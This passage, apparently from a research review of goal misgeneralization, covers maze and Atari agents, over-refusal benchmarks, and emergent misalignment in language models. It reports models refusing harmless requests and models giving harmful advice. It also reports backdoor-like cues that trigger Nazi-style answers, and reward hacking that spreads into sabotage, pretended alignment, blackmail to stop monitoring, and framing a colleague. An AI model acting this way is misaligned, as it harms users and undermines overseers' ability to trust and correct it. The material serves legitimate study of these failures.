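The red diamond is the only goal here for which colour gains more. The agent trained on it did prefer red, but more strongly than one would expect from such a close split.

The entries for pairs of features also look sensible. Training on diamonds raised the value of circles (1.28), and training on rings raised the value of hollow diamonds (0.73), although neither circles nor hollow diamonds had ever been goals. Each object is only 16 pixels wide, so two filled shapes or two outlined ones may well look alike to the network. Training on crosses lowered the value of every other shape.

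### Blocking in rats

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that what an animal has already learned can prevent it from learning something new. *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (Pearce and Bouton, 2001) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Kamin gave rats a foot shock after a signal A. Once the rats had learned to expect the shock after A, he presented A together with a new signal B, followed by the same shock. The rats learned very little about B, an effect known as blocking.

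The standard explanation is a rule that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. On each trial, the strength of the association between signal A and the shock changes by

ΔV_A = αβ(λ − V_T).

Here λ is the strength that the shock can support, V_T is the combined strength of all the signals present, and α and β are learning rates that depend on the signal and the shock, respectively. Earlier theories compared λ with each signal's own strength, so they predicted that the rats would learn about B as if A were not there. In Rescorla and Wagner's rule, A's strength already brings V_T close to λ, so B gains almost none.

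Brown and Young say that their model strongly resembles Rescorla and Wagner's. The target value 1/τ corresponds to λ, and the value of the whole object to V_T. If colour and shape have equal learning rates and λ is 2, Rescorla and Wagner's rule produces exactly the weights in the worked example. Black still gains 0.5 because the blocking is only partial. The cross accounts for only half of the target value when the second stage begins, whereas Kamin's rats had already learned to expect the full shock from A alone.

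Changes in attention could also explain blocking. Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals stop paying attention to signals that predict worse than others do. Pearce and Bouton conclude from evidence on both sides that blocking probably has several causes. Attention can also carry over from one task to the next. Animals that have learned that colour signals food and the angle of lines does not will learn a new distinction between colours faster than a new one between angles. Brown and Young's model can't produce this effect because S stays the same through all the stages, so training on red can raise the value of red but can't make the agent more sensitive to colour in general.

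### Features or whole objects

Both models assume that the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts. Pearce proposed instead that an animal forms one association with the whole pattern and responds to a new pattern according to how similar it is. He measured the similarity of two patterns by

N_C² / (N_P × N_P′),

where N_P and N_P′ are the numbers of elements in the two patterns and N_C is the number they have in common. A red cross and a red ring share one feature out of two, so their similarity is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25.

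In the worked example, Pearce's theory gives the red cross a strength of 2 in the first stage. A quarter of this carries over to the black cross, which then has to gain only 1.5 of its own. The red ring gets 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the black ring 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. The agent should still favour red, but by much less than if the values of features added up. An effect of training order therefore does not prove that an agent values features separately.

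Pearce and Bouton describe an experiment with pigeons for which the two theories predict different results. The birds got food after signal A and after the pair BC, but not after all three signals together. By Pearce's formula, ABC has a similarity of 0.67 to BC and 0.33 to A, so the birds should find it harder to tell ABC from BC than from A. Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts the opposite, because B and C add up to a strong signal for food. The pigeons behaved as Pearce predicted. But when other experimenters tested animals with new combinations of familiar signals, some results favoured one theory and some the other.

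The results from Brown and Young's agents don't settle the question either. A version of the model with extra weights for pairs of features predicted less well than the main model, but it also lacked the entries of S that connect one feature with another, so the extra weights may not explain the difference.

### Shepard's law of generalization

Predicting how a learner will treat a new object requires knowing how similar the learner finds it to the old ones. Blough's *Experimental Measurement and Computation of Similarity* shows why this is difficult, using a 1956 experiment by Guttman and Kalish. They rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit at 550 nanometres, then stopped the rewards and showed the birds 11 wavelengths from 490 to 610. The pigeons pecked less the further the wavelength was from 550, but the decline was uneven. They pecked more at 560 than at 540, although both are 10 nanometres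 away.

A curve of this kind, called a generalization gradient, compares each light only with the one used in training. The birds pecked about equally at 540 and 570, but those two lights probably didn't look alike to them. Guttman and Kalish had also trained other birds at other wavelengths, so the psychologist Roger Shepard could compare their gradients. He found that if he stretched some parts of the wavelength scale and squeezed others, mainly the part around 570, all the gradients took on about the same shape. As Blough points out, this could have failed, since it works only if one scale of similarity underlies all the gradients. Brown and Young make a similar assumption when they fit a single matrix S to 298 agents.

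Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that on such a scale the probability of generalizing falls exponentially with distance. If it halves over a certain distance, it falls to a quarter over twice that distance. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain why this would make sense. An animal that finds one plant edible can assume that the plant belongs to some kind whose members are all edible, but it has to estimate from that one example how far the kind extends.

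On a single dimension, suppose the edible kind covers an interval of length s. If the interval contains the first plant, it also contains another at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, provided that s is greater than d. The animal doesn't know s, so it has to average over all possible lengths. The least committal assumption is that lengths follow an exponential distribution with some rate k. Long intervals are more likely to contain the first plant, so they get more weight in the average, in proportion to their length:

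∫ k²s e^(−ks) (1 − d/s) ds = e^(−kd), with s running from d to infinity.

The result is exactly Shepard's law. Other reasonable assumptions about the lengths give curves close to it.

The evidence for Shepard's law is fairly good but not entirely consistent. In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, bees followed the law when experimenters varied the distance or direction of a landmark. Staddon and Reid (1990), in *On the Dynamics of Generalization*, object that measured gradients are often bell-shaped rather than exponential, and suggest a simple spreading process that could produce either shape.

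Brown and Young cite Shepard's work as related to their own. They don't use his formula, but their model produces a similar pattern. In the worked example, after training on the red cross alone, the odds of reaching an object rather than nothing are 7.4 to 1 for a red cross, 2.7 to 1 for a red ring and 1 to 1 for a black ring. Each missing feature divides the odds by the same factor, about 2.7. This follows from the formula Brown and Young chose for the probabilities, so it isn't independent evidence for Shepard's law.

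Earlier training can also change which things seem similar. Shepard and Kannappan simulated a small network with 20 stimuli in a row, such as tones of rising pitch. They taught it ten responses one after another, always rewarding the same five neighbouring stimuli. When they taught it a new response to one of the five, the response spread to the other four but dropped more sharply than before at the old borders. The network had kept the category's boundary even though the new response was unrelated to the earlier ones. An agent might do the same with shapes or colours, and a fixed S would not capture this effect either.

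### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young measured the model's error by the KL divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes for each pair of objects. They compared it with simpler versions, and with the lowest errors possible if one fits values directly to each agent's observed choices. They also fitted the model to one-stage agents only and used it to predict the two-stage agents:

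| Method | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No links between different features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Best sum of features for each agent | 0.125 | – |
| Best single ranking for each agent | 0.092 | – |

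The full model, with 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, comes close to the best that any sum of features could achieve. It picked the agent's favourite in 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. The gap between the last two rows means some of the agents' preferences are for particular combinations of colour and shape, which no sum of separate features can represent.

Predictions based only on the last stage are much worse, so the first stage clearly matters. However, a model that includes both stages but leaves out their order does almost as well as one that includes it. One reason is that order can have little effect on most of these agents. Of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors, 48 had goals with no common feature and eight trained on the same goal twice, leaving 40 whose goals shared exactly one feature. The error measure is also not very sensitive to order. In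 the worked example, fitting both stages at once makes red and black equal, which misses the agent's preference for the red ring entirely, but the error for that pair is only about 0.03. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but accounts for a small part of the variation, and that their model may not yet describe this effect correctly.

The experiment is also limited by having only one random seed for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents with identical training can differ in which colour or shape they follow, so the red diamond agent's preference for red could be a peculiarity of that run. Averages over many agents are more reliable, but the 96 two-stage agents started as copies of 12 first-stage agents, so an oddity in one first-stage agent would reappear in eight two-stage agents.

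All the agents used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might make salient features and earlier goals less important. They are interested in the question partly because developers train language models in many stages, but agents in mazes can't show how strongly early training persists in language models.

Longer sequences of training stages would be a harder test of the model. If training kept switching between the red cross and the black cross, the weights in the worked example would approach 0.67 for red, 0.67 for black and 1.33 for cross, the same values as if the agent had trained on both at once. The agent should then gradually lose its preference for the colour it met first. Brown and Young trained their agents in at most two stages, so this prediction is still untested.

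## How to tell a wrong category from a loss of skill

An agent that scores badly in a new situation may be pursuing the wrong things, or it may no longer be able to play. The two problems need different remedies. A mouse that runs skilfully to an empty corner needs training in which the cheese isn't always in the corner, while one that gets stuck against walls needs practice in more varied mazes. The risks also differ, as Langosco and colleagues point out, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, but a competent one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad situations. Their definition of goal misgeneralization differs from that of Shah and colleagues, and the two sometimes classify the same case differently.

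### Agents and devices

The definition of Langosco and colleagues compares two explanations of an agent's path through its environment. On one explanation, the path comes from an agent in the strict sense, which picks its moves to reach some goal. On the other, it comes from a device, which follows a fixed rule and has no aim, such as "walk straight ahead until there is a wall, then turn left". If τ is the path, its probabilities under the two explanations are

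- p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over the possible reward functions R
- p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over the possible devices d

where η(R) and η(d) are the weights given to each goal and each device in advance. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. If p_dev is larger, the failure is one of capability.

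Suppose a mouse makes 20 moves in a row that each bring it closer to one square, in a grid with 100 equally likely goals. An agent that heads for this square but moves at random 10% of the time makes each of these moves with probability 0.925, and all 20 with probability 0.21. Multiplying by 1/100, the weight given to each goal, gives 0.002. A device that always moves at random would produce the same path about once in a trillion attempts. Other devices might be more likely to produce it, but only if some simple rule happens to fit the path.

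Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid. Every accessible square was a possible goal, and the devices could detect only whether the next cell was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability of an agent is p_agt/(p_agt + p_dev). In the middle columns, a smaller number means a better explanation:

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
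|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Mostly random steps from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misdirected policy looks as much like an agent as the successful one, and we can distinguish them only by their reward. The odds are about 14 to 1 that the failed policy is a device rather than an agent.

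The researchers generated these paths by rule rather than recording them from trained agents. The failed policy, for example, moved randomly for up to 50 steps unless it reached a memorised route, which it then followed to the goal. The check therefore shows only that the formula sorts clear cases correctly, not how it would classify a trained network.

Comparing goal-based and device explanations would be hard for a trained network. Any policy counts as a device, so the network that plays CoinRun is a device that predicts the agent's moves as well as anything could. A goal-based explanation beats it only because the network is one of an enormous number of possible networks and so gets a tiny weight. The result therefore depends on how someone assigns the weights. "Move right and jump over obstacles" could reasonably be listed as a goal or as a device. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge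 that useful weights for goals are hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments.

### Whether the agent could have succeeded

Shah and colleagues add that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation and its behaviour fits some other goal. They call a system capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with training a new system from scratch. They stress that this definition is provisional.

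The mouse that chose between a yellow gem and a red line is hard to classify because the two definitions probably lead to different answers. Suppose the designer meant the mouse to seek lines, and it runs to the gem in one of the many levels where the line had vanished from its small picture. Under the first definition this is goal misgeneralization, because the mouse heads efficiently for a target and earns no reward. Under the second it is probably a capability failure, because no tuning could teach the mouse to run straight to a line it can't see. At best it could learn to search the maze.

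The second answer seems better here, since a mouse that can't detect the line has not chosen the gem over it. But the requirement is less helpful when an agent receives the information and ignores it, like those that missed a green line because they relied on the red channel. Tuning could presumably teach such an agent to use the green channel. The agent would count as capable if this took 1% of the original training, but not if it took nearly all of it. Shah and colleagues set no threshold between these extremes, and applying their definition strictly would require a new training experiment for each suspected failure.

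### Simplified Atari games

Any player may do worse when a game gets harder, so a lower score on a harder game is poor evidence of wrong categories. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to make games easier instead. They used HackAtari, which creates more than 200 variations on classic Atari games by overwriting parts of a game's memory while it runs. They tested agents from six training methods on about 30 variations of 17 games, without further training.

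To check that the changes were simplifications, the researchers recruited people online to play one game each. The players practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and a changed version for 15 more. The researchers kept 128 of the 160 people who finished, leaving out those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. Average scores were higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games in this part of the study.

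These are some of the scores before and after the change, for agents from two common training methods, PPO and IMPALA, and for people:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
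| Boxing: player's figure coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of random play before measuring losses, so a loss of 100% means the agent did no better than random play. IMPALA agents lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents generally lost more. Agents given a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels handled colour changes well but still lost heavily in most games where the rules or movements changed. The best of these agents, which chose its actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games.

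The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Everyone played the changed version last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The sample instruction page described the change to players ("All cars are stopped"), but the agents could not be given this information. Only eight or nine people played each game, and in Pong and Space Invaders the uncertainty ranges before and after the change overlap widely. People also started from a much lower level than the agents. In Boxing they did worse than random play in both versions, and in the changed Pong they scored only three points more than the PPO agents whose performance had supposedly collapsed.

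These problems don't explain the agents' losses. If an agent crosses a busy road 31 times but a road full of parked cars only 8 times, it has learned something odd, no matter how well people do.

### Following the opponent in Pong

The clearest explanation of such a loss comes from Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the correlation between its paddle's height and the ball's is above 99%. An agent can therefore return the ball by keeping its own paddle level with the opponent's.

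In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a Pong agent whose policy they could read as a decision tree. In the situation they examined, the agent chose its move by the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the ball's position hardly mattered. They suggest that the opponent's paddle may even have been a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

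Researchers tested this explanation by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing as usual. The ball and the agent's paddle looked the same, but the agent's score fell to the level of random play. Ordinary deep networks trained on pixels, whose policies nobody could read, failed in the same way.

Importance maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture affects a network's output, had not revealed the problem. For the Pong networks, the maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which are the objects a good player should watch.

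These maps can mislead. Suppose an agent moves level with the opponent's paddle when the ball is approaching and otherwise stays put. Its moves depend on the ball and both paddles, so all three should light up on a map. But the map wouldn't show that the agent uses the ball only to decide when to move, not where to go.

Langosco and colleagues had a related problem with their maps of the CoinRun critic. Such maps can show whether a pixel raises or lowers the critic's estimate, as well as by how much, but deadly saws sometimes appeared to raise it. The researchers could not make sense of the signs of the effects, so they considered only their size.

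Removing the opponent from the list of objects fixed the readable agent, which then learned to play both the ordinary game and the one with an invisible opponent. It returned the ball at steep angles that were hard for the opponent to reach. The agent therefore did not need to know the opponent's position to play well.

Agents differ in how much they depend on the opponent. In tests by Blüml and colleagues, IMPALA agents lost only three points when the opponent stood still. An agent trained on ordinary pictures fell from 18 points to −15, while two kinds of agent that received pictures with the objects picked out by masks fell from 18 or 19 points to 12. Changing how an agent receives its input can apparently weaken the shortcut even when the opponent stays visible.

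### What a drop in score can show

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. A lower score on an easier game does show that the policy depended on something that changed, but this could be a proxy for the right target, a memorised route or just the familiar look of the screen. An earlier study helps to separate these. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, also trained new agents directly on the changed games, using PPO:

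| Game and change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the change | Trained and tested on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing: only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

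In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents trained on the simplified game scored zero. The simplified game removes the usual dangers, so a player can walk safely to the end of the level, but the agents never got far enough by trial and error to discover the reward for doing so. Their zero scores are therefore poor evidence of a wrong category.

In Kangaroo, the reward is also flawed. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. An agent that learns to punch monkeys is specification gaming, because it pursues the score instead of the rescue. When the monkeys disappear, it has nothing to punch and scores zero. This looks like the other failures in the table but has a different cause.

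Scores in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man follow almost the same pattern. In both games, agents could learn the changed version, but agents trained on the original could not play it. The Ms. Pac-Man agents lacked a skill, since they had probably memorised a route through one maze instead of learning to navigate, whereas the Pong agents relied on a proxy. Researchers could not have found this difference from the scores alone, but they could read a policy and then test what it appeared to depend on.

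Evidence of a wrong category has to show the agent competently doing something else. The version of Pong with a motionless opponent is more useful here than the one with an invisible opponent. An invisible opponent leaves a paddle-following agent with nothing to follow, so it should play badly in no particular way. If the opponent is visible but still, the agent should move its paddle to the same height and stay there while the ball goes past, which an agent confused by the change would not reliably do. Recording the paddle's height as well as the score would distinguish a wrong category from a loss of skill.

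The same approach could help with Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across the road. The PPO agents may be waiting for the stopped cars to pass, over-extending the category of dangerous cars to harmless ones. Alternatively, the lack of movement in the picture may disrupt their behavior. Agents that are waiting for cars should still cross promptly wherever no car is near, while agents disrupted by the lack of movement should not.

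Even a perfect record of the paddle's movements would not show whether the Pong agent has the wrong goal or a mistaken belief, because both would produce the same moves. Delfosse and colleagues treat the case as one of misaligned goals, but Blüml and colleagues describe the agent as using the opponent to estimate where the ball is. On that description, the agent's target is the ball, but like the medical AI it has a mistaken belief, here about the ball's position. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to repair the agent, since removing the misleading input works either way.

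### Signals for cheese inside the maze network

When behaviour doesn't settle such questions, researchers can look for the target inside the network. Mini and colleagues did this with the mouse trained with cheese in the top right 5-by-5 squares, which later went sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Its network has 3.5 million adjustable numbers. About halfway through, the network represents the maze with 32,768 values, called activations, arranged in 128 channels of 16-by-16 grids.

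The researchers looked at these grids for mazes with cheese in different places and found 11 channels that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the strongest positive values appear at the cheese's position and move when the cheese moves.

A signal can track something without affecting behaviour, so researchers tested whether the mouse uses these 11 channels. They replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze to see whether the mouse's most likely move changed at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, although they probably carry some other information too, since some moves changed even when that position was the same.

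The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value, as if there were cheese at the corresponding place in the maze. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. At other times it ignored the false signal, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. It was harder to draw the mouse to places far from its usual path towards the top right.

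The researchers measured this control by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the way to a target, which makes long and short paths comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, these values mean that the mouse reaches the target without a wrong move only 1.3% (0.647¹⁰) and 2.6% of the time, respectively. The mouse may still arrive after a detour, but this is far from full control. Moving the real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

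Mini and colleagues also changed many activations at once. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations, which they call the cheese vector. They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with an altered version whose open path reached higher into the top right. In tests on 100 mazes, the vectors worked in one direction only:

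| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No clear change | Mouse seeks the cheese less |
| Top right corner | Mouse seeks the corner more | No clear reduction |

When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, both effects appeared. This is decent evidence that the network contains at least two partly separate tendencies, one towards cheese and one towards the corner.

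The edits may have given the mouse wrong information about the maze without changing what it wants. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as making the network blind to the cheese, and a false signal in channel 55 may work like an illusion of cheese. The corner vector is harder to explain this way, although it too comes from a change in what the mouse sees.

The channels help show whether a mouse that walks past cheese has failed to notice it. They mark cheese even outside the training region, and the same mouse reaches such cheese in many mazes. When it goes to the usual corner instead, it is therefore unlikely to have missed the cheese. This comes close to showing the capability that Shah and colleagues require. The result applies to one network, in a simple world where people can easily recognise a grid that lights up at the cheese.

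### Policies that people can read

Researchers can avoid much of this investigation by building an agent whose policy is readable from the start. The agent that exposed the Pong shortcut first receives a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour. Formulas written by people then calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and another program converts the network into a decision tree. In a skiing game, one branch of the tree makes the agent steer right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

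When people chose which objects and relations to include, these agents scored about as well as deep networks, or better, in nine Atari games. This structure also lets a designer correct the agents easily, by deleting a suspicious relation and retraining or by adding a reward based on a relation that matters. In Kangaroo, an extra reward for getting closer to the baby led the readable agents to climb up and finish the level.

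The method needs a lot of prepared knowledge. In the main experiments, the objects came from the game's memory, so the agents never had to recognise them in a picture. When the researchers simulated an imperfect detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, neural versions of the agents did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo. Without the precomputed relations between objects, the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games, because a tree can't easily compute distances. Games with mazes would need further concepts, such as paths and walls.

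SYMPOL, a method that Sascha Marton and colleagues published in 2025, trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning, so nothing is lost in converting a network into one. But a readable policy can still be bad. The tree-based agent had learned rules that suited only one layout, so it got stuck when researchers moved its goal and the lava.

Readers also need to know the game well enough to recognise a bad rule. A branch that compares the heights of the two paddles might seem sensible to someone who doesn't know that the opponent follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues noticed that the opponent does this only because the rule struck them as odd and they then studied how the opponent moves.

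## Language models that extend a narrow lesson too widely

Nobody can read a language model's policy as a decision tree, so most of the evidence about its categories comes from what it writes. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample conversations. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the computer requested both values before answering. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But given 6 + 2, it responded with "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied.

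The samples fit the rule "ask for each unknown, then answer", but they also fit "ask at least one question, then answer". They fit "ask exactly two questions" too, but a model following that rule would have failed with one or three unknowns. The model could still do the sum, since it eventually got it right. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once the model knew all the variables, so the samples apparently influenced the model more than the instruction did.

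Shah and colleagues' other case is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned, or trained further, with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculate that its fine-tuning included few harmful questions, so the feedback fitted the rule "always give an informative answer" as well as the intended rule, "give an informative answer if the question is harmless".

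They are not sure that this was a wrong generalization. OpenAI told the people who compared answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were simply inconsistent.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and models can over-extend this category. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 models that anyone can download. One of their tests, OR-Bench, contains harmless requests worded like harmful ones, along with some that really are harmful. These are five of the results:

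| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of answering harmful ones (−0.03). If the models differed only in how cautious they were, those that refused more harmless requests should have answered fewer harmful ones. Airavata both over-extends and under-extends the category of harmful requests, so making it more or less cautious would reduce one error and increase the other. Qwen kept both rates low on this test despite being a small model.

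Some refusals seem to depend on a topic or a word. Llama-3-8B declined to help create a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. It also refused to respond to a user who had expressed pride in being Jewish, saying that a reply might seem discriminatory. The related Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The models are mostly small and old by the standards of late 2026, so we can infer little about the best current ones from these rates.

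In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and controlled the wording more tightly. They wrote 47 sets of three requests for help with protein design. The task is the same within each set, but the protein comes from a human, a dangerous pathogen, or an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. In May 2026, the refusal rates of 19 models ranged from less than 1% to 94.9%, the rate for Kimi K2.6. A third of the requests concerned ordinary human proteins, so even if Kimi K2.6 refused all the others, it must have refused at least about 85% of these.

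The researchers also subtracted each model's refusal rate for human proteins from its rate for the most dangerous group. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference (0.787), although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Whether a large difference is desirable depends on what the designer intended, because even the requests about dangerous organisms described legitimate research. The refusals from Anthropic's models are also hard to interpret, because nearly all of these refusals followed a few fixed templates, which suggests that a separate filter blocked the requests before the model could answer.

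### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

The errors described so far stay fairly close to the training. Jan Betley and colleagues report a much wider extension in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026). They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce sample answers and involves no reward. In their 6,000 samples, users asked for help with Python code, and the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. After this training, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

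*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites two rates from this work. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% rate is a better guide to the model's general behavior. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that a loss of skill would not count as misalignment.

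Betley and colleagues included two control groups of models. They trained one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code as the misaligned models, but with users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither control group became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect, since the second group also learned to write the same flawed programs.

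A second project by Betley and others, *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (December 2025), used training answers that were individually harmless. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the data included 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as the assistant's favourite composer. These questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary samples.

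When a question asked for that format, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 often behaved like Hitler. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, it gave his name as its own 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. The model had thus extended the 90 answers to opinions that none of them contained, but only when a question asked for the format. Otherwise, it behaved normally.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

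Dubiński and colleagues suspected that the usual remedies for emergent misalignment might restrict it in the same way instead of removing it. They tested models on the eight standard questions, with and without a cue that resembled the training data. The cue was usually an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table also includes the original result for GPT-4o:

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
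|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary help | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary help | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary help | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary samples | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

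Even a small share of ordinary samples made GPT-4o look safe on the standard questions, but with the cue it still gave misaligned answers about a quarter of the time. Training on ordinary samples afterwards worked far better, though a trace of the earlier lesson remained, as in Brown and Young's maze agents. In the last row, the cue was a note saying that the user was preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with this note, so the note does not cause the misbehaviour on its own. It had little effect on GPT-4o after the same training (0.3%), so the original control remains valid for that model.

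A cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The training data supported a narrow rule, "poison the fish", but the fishing cue led the model to misbehave in ways unrelated to recipes.

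A developer who knows about the fish recipes can write a test that includes a fishing trip, but one who doesn't know that the training data contain anything harmful is unlikely to guess the cue and will probably find nothing wrong.

### Reward hacking that spreads

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues report the main result from reinforcement learning in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They trained models on coding tasks with flaws that let a model earn the reward by cheating. The models learned to cheat, and then sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than they were.

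According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to repair these models with further training on conversations. The misbehaviour disappeared from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread of misconduct with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that a correct program failed and only a cheating one passed, for example by stopping itself before the tests ran. The instructions hinted at such tricks, and by the end of training the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

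The researchers then gave the models opportunities for other kinds of misconduct. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system to monitor it. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by framing a colleague for a regulatory violation. Misconduct rose along with cheating during training, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. There was also less misconduct in another control, in which the researchers repaired the flaws in the tasks.

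The cheating is specification gaming because the tests reward it, but nothing rewarded the blackmail or false accusations, so they result from generalization. Reward-model over-optimization involves only specification gaming, since the bad answers themselves earn high scores.

### Why permission changes what a model learns

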